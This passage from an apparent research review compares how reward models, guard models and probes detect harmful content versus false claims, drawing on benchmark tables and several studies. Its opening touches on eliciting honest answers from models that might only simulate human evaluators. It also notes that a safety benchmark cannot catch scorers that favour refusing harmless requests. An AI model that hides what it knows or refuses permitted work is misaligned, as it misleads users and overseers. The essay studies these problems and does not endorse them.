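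This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a method can't guarantee an honest model, but not that a dishonest one is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the model's behavior, such as its activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence from inside the model as feedback.

Results from truth probes suggest that models often contain the information a direct translator would need. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes drawing out this information by training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling the model how good the evaluator is each time, so that developers can later ask for answers suited to an ideal evaluator.

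A human simulator would be less of a problem in a guard model. Developers mostly want a guard model to predict what careful annotators would say about a message, so simulating them is close to the right behavior. The simulator goes wrong when annotators can't recognize the harm, for example when code contains a hidden flaw that would let an attacker in.

### Signs of harm and signs of falsehood

Harmful text is often recognizable from its topic and wording. A threat usually contains threatening words, and a request for help with a weapon usually mentions the weapon. The sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on 3 July" is false, but nothing in it shows that it is false.

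In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested which features of a text stand out to a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, when nobody provides labels for the task. They got true-or-false judgments from the model by prompting alone, by looking for a direction in its activations that separated opposite answers, or by training a probe on simple comparisons of numbers.

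One dataset contained statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. With a prompt for political leaning, every method's output matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels, and the same was true of nearly all the methods with a prompt for accuracy.

Toxicity was similarly prominent in a set of comments from news sites. Even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, almost every method's output tracked toxicity at least about as closely as it tracked explicitness.

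The effect depended on which feature competed with truth. In another test, the methods had to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. Adding punctuation to a randomly chosen solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but adding a statement that a character agreed with the solution lowered it by more than 10.

These results fit the idea that toxicity stands out more than truth, but Canavan and colleagues did not compare the two directly. Training on labels can also teach a model to use a less prominent feature. In the news comments, toxicity interfered with detecting another kind of unwanted content, so a prominent feature can cause errors in a harm classifier too.

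### Picking the right answer from four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same scorers on both safety and factuality. Most of the scorers are reward models, and the rest are language models instructed to judge the answers. Each item has a prompt and four answers, one right and three wrong, and a scorer gets credit if it ranks the right answer highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

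In the factuality items, the wrong answers contain errors, often in otherwise sensible text. One wrong answer to a question about Test and one-day cricket includes a made-up bonus for hitting sixes. In the safety items, the right answer declines at least part of a request, such as one for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the other three comply.

All 21 systems in the main results scored higher on safety than on factuality. The gap ranged from 4 to 24 percentage points and averaged 16. The table shows the systems with the smallest and largest gaps, and the one with the best overall score.

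| System | Factuality | Safety | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (smallest gap) | 87.2% | 91.3% | 4.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (best overall) | 84.6% | 96.7% | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (largest gap) | 67.4% | 90.9% | 23.5 |

The gap is consistent, but it doesn't prove that harm is easier to recognize than falsehood. Each item in the safety set has one answer that refuses and three that comply, so a scorer that always preferred refusals could do very well without judging the prompt. Malik and colleagues describe the set as a test of complying or refusing correctly, but it has no items where refusing is wrong, so it can't detect a scorer that would also reject harmless requests.

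The researchers also made the safety set less contentious by leaving out several categories in which people disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective questions. They checked every remaining item by hand. The factuality labels came from GPT-4o, which judged whether each answer was accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. The filtering probably removed many difficult items, but a scorer still loses credit if it is right and both models are wrong.

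The size of the gap also depends on where the wrong answers came from. Some factual errors came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes, and others from models that made mistakes on their own. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural mistakes, so a set containing only those would probably have shown a larger gap.

### One detector for both tasks

A fairer comparison would use the same detector and the same number of examples for both tasks. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) does this with kNNGuard, a detector that needs no training. For each task, kNNGuard stores 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable examples. It finds the 13 that most resemble a new text, and its risk score is the share that are unacceptable, with closer examples given more weight. If nine of the 13 were unacceptable and all were equally close, the score would be 9/13,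 or 0.69.

How the detector represents text determines what counts as a resemblance. One version uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a small separate model produces to summarize a text. The other places an instruction for the task before the text and uses a language model's activations at the last token.

The texts in the harm task included hate speech, violence and self-harm. In the other task, each text had a passage, a question and an answer, and the detector had to flag answers that the passage didn't support. The table gives the AUROC, and its ranges cover the results from two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B.

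| Representation and text length | Harm | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, over 1,000 tokens | 0.76–0.81 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Activations, up to 256 tokens | 0.71–0.78 | above 0.99 |
| Activations, over 1,000 tokens | 0.52–0.59 | 0.51–0.60 |

Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, which is often enough to detect harm. Ronchetti found signs of harm throughout the long texts. A 256-token piece from the beginning, middle or end was enough for an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88. But a supported and an unsupported answer to the same question have the same topic, and embeddings did no better than chance at separating them.

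The embedding model processed only the first 256 tokens, which cut off the answer in every long text, but this doesn't fully explain the result. On short texts, which fit within the limit, its AUROC for unsupported answers was still only 0.51 to 0.52. A different embedding model that could process the whole text reached only 0.48 on the long ones.

On short texts, activations reversed the order, making unsupported answers easier to detect than harm. A language model can compare an answer with the passage as it processes them, and its activations separated supported from unsupported answers almost perfectly but were much less useful for harm. Some of this difference may come from the data, because all the short reference examples of supported and unsupported answers came from one of the benchmark's six collections. The detector may have benefited from patterns in how that collection's wrong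 answers were written.

On long texts, activations did poorly at detecting both harm and unsupported answers, partly because all the reference examples were short. Ronchetti added longer examples and, for harm, scored the text at every 256th token instead of only at the end. The average AUROC for harm rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The best result for unsupported answers on long texts was 0.61. The answer came last, so activations from earlier in the text couldn't contain information about it.

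A passage can also support an answer that is false. If the passage repeats the Great Wall myth, an answer that repeats it counts as supported. The detector can at least check the answer against the passage, which a classifier can't do when it has to judge a birthday by itself.

### Harm that is hard to classify

Some harm leaves few signs in the wording, as in the finance prompt about high haircuts. Whether text counts as harmful can also depend on a site's content policy or on who is asking, since a request for someone's home address could come from a courier or a stalker.

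Malicious computer commands are another difficult case. Canavan and colleagues tested whether their methods could separate them from safe commands without labels. Because most commands are safe in practice, the researchers also tried sets of examples in which at least 99% were safe. With those sets, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That method, a probe trained on true and false comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. A truth probe could be used because the test turned the harm question into a true-or-false claim that the commands were suspicious.

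Judgments of harm also vary. The language model that labeled severity for Ding and colleagues matched human annotators on only 63% to 70% of texts. By comparison, the two models that checked factuality in *RewardBench 2* agreed about 70% of the time, and InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time on which answer was better. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which kind of label is noisier, but they give little reason to think that people agree much more on harm than on other judgments.

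In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that reward models are more fragile on safety than on mathematics and code. They tested 26 reward models on pairs of answers from RM-Bench, a benchmark with separate parts for chat, mathematics, code, requests a model should refuse and requests it should accept. They changed the prompts in five ways, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and changed the answers in five ways, such as translating them or replacing words with synonyms.

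For each pair, the researchers compared the reward model's confidence in the better answer before and after the change. They divided the average fall by the standard deviation of the changes to get an effect size. If confidence fell by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size would be 0.25. To check whether chance could explain the result, they randomly flipped the signs of the changes many times and counted how often this gave a result at least as large.

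Far fewer models lost a significant amount of confidence on mathematics and code than on chat and the two safety parts. On chat, 21 of the 26 models were vulnerable to at least one change. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective subjects and brittle in subjective ones.

Lower confidence doesn't always lead to a wrong choice, since a reward model whose confidence in the better answer falls from 95% to 80% still prefers it. RM-Bench also has no separate section for factual questions. Mathematics and code are unusually easy to verify because a program can often check the answer, which it can't do when the question is whether a joke is cruel.

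Even so, a reward model may have difficulty judging answers that a program can check. On the mathematics items in *RewardBench 2*, the 21 systems averaged 72%, compared with 77% on factuality and 92% on safety. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on mathematics (89.8%) than on safety (88.1%), perhaps because it can work through a problem before judging the answers.

### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

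*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that it is easier to learn what people reject than what they prefer, which is a more general reason why harm might be easy to classify. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking, why, and what they already know. The qualities that make an answer good also affect one another, and the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise.

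Prohibitions are simpler, according to Cheng. A prohibition either applies or doesn't, regardless of other rules. People can check it without working out everything the user wants, and it stays the same across contexts. Each new prohibition also narrows the range of permitted answers, so with enough of them, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

This might help explain why a guard model is more reliable than a model tuned on preferences. It doesn't explain a difference between harm and truth, because Cheng lists factual errors alongside safety violations as easy cases. Cheng's example of a factual error is calling Paris the capital of Germany, which most models could identify as a mistake because Berlin appears so often as the capital in their training text.

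A rarely mentioned birthday is a harder test of the argument. Cheng relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. But a date of birth isn't a universal claim, and refuting a wrong date requires some information about the right one. Learning that particular dates are wrong also helps very little, while one correct example would supply the answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and training rules out ten wrong ones, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.27% to 0.28%.

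Harm doesn't fit the description perfectly either. Content policies differ between sites, and even a short list of banned behaviors covers an unlimited number of texts. A model that refused every request would satisfy every safety prohibition but be useless. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still require learning from positive preferences.

The paper has no new experiments. Its evidence includes an earlier finding that penalizing wrong solutions to math problems, without rewarding correct ones, worked as well as PPO. This is good evidence that a model can learn from negative feedback. But the method requires identifying the wrong solutions first, which is easy with an answer key and much harder for claims that nobody can readily check.

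### Separating the objective, the labels and the text

A difference in how well models classify harm and truth could come from the training objective, the labels or the information available in the text. Comparing a guard model with a chatbot can't separate these causes, because the two usually differ in all three. Their tasks also differ, since the guard model chooses between two labels while the chatbot has to produce a correct answer from a huge number of possibilities.

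The training objective doesn't explain the gap between safety and factuality within a single reward model, which scores both with the same learned function. It also doesn't explain kNNGuard's results with embeddings, since the detector had no training for either task and used the same embedding model for both.

Changing the training data can make the gap much larger or smaller. Malik and colleagues trained reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on two collections of comparisons, one from the Tülu project and one from Skywork. The table shows the results for those built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

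| Training comparisons | Factuality | Safety | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 75.4% | 86.7% | 11.3 |
| Skywork | 62.5% | 92.0% | 29.5 |
| Both | 74.3% | 89.6% | 15.3 |

Four other starting models of similar size showed the same pattern, with gaps of 7 to 9 points on the Tülu data and 23 to 29 points on the Skywork data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the collections also contain different prompts and the Tülu one is more than three times as large. The researchers also picked the best result from several training settings. But with the same kind of loss, switching from Tülu to Skywork data more than doubled the gap, and none of the data reversed it.

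In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) traced a safety problem to particular training comparisons. They started with a reward model that was trained on the Skywork data and favored long and heavily formatted answers. When the better answer was shorter or plainer than the worse one, the model chose correctly only 42.4% of the time, worse than guessing.

They estimated how each training comparison affected this bias, gave some comparisons more weight and others less, and trained the model again. Accuracy on these difficult pairs rose to 56.6% but collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this collapse to a small class of comparisons and confirmed this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one factor to see what changes. The comparisons and their labels stayed the same, so the weight given to each kind of example can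 by itself affect a safety score.

Missing information is a separate problem that neither a better objective nor better labels can solve. A classifier would need a reliable source to check a little-known person's birthday, and information about who is asking to judge whether a request for a home address is harmful.
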